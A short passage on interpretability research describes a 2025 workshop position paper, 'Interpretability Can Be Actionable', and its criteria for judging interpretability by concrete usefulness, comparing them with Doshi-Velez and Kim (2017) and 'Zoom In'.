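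Discussions at the 2025 actionable workshop also contributed to a position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, which argues that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions and improvements. Its checklist includes beating simpler methods, such as changing the prompt or training the model further, and producing explanations that are useful to the people they are meant for. The second criterion is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended in 2017 and far from the purely scientific standard of *Zoom In*.
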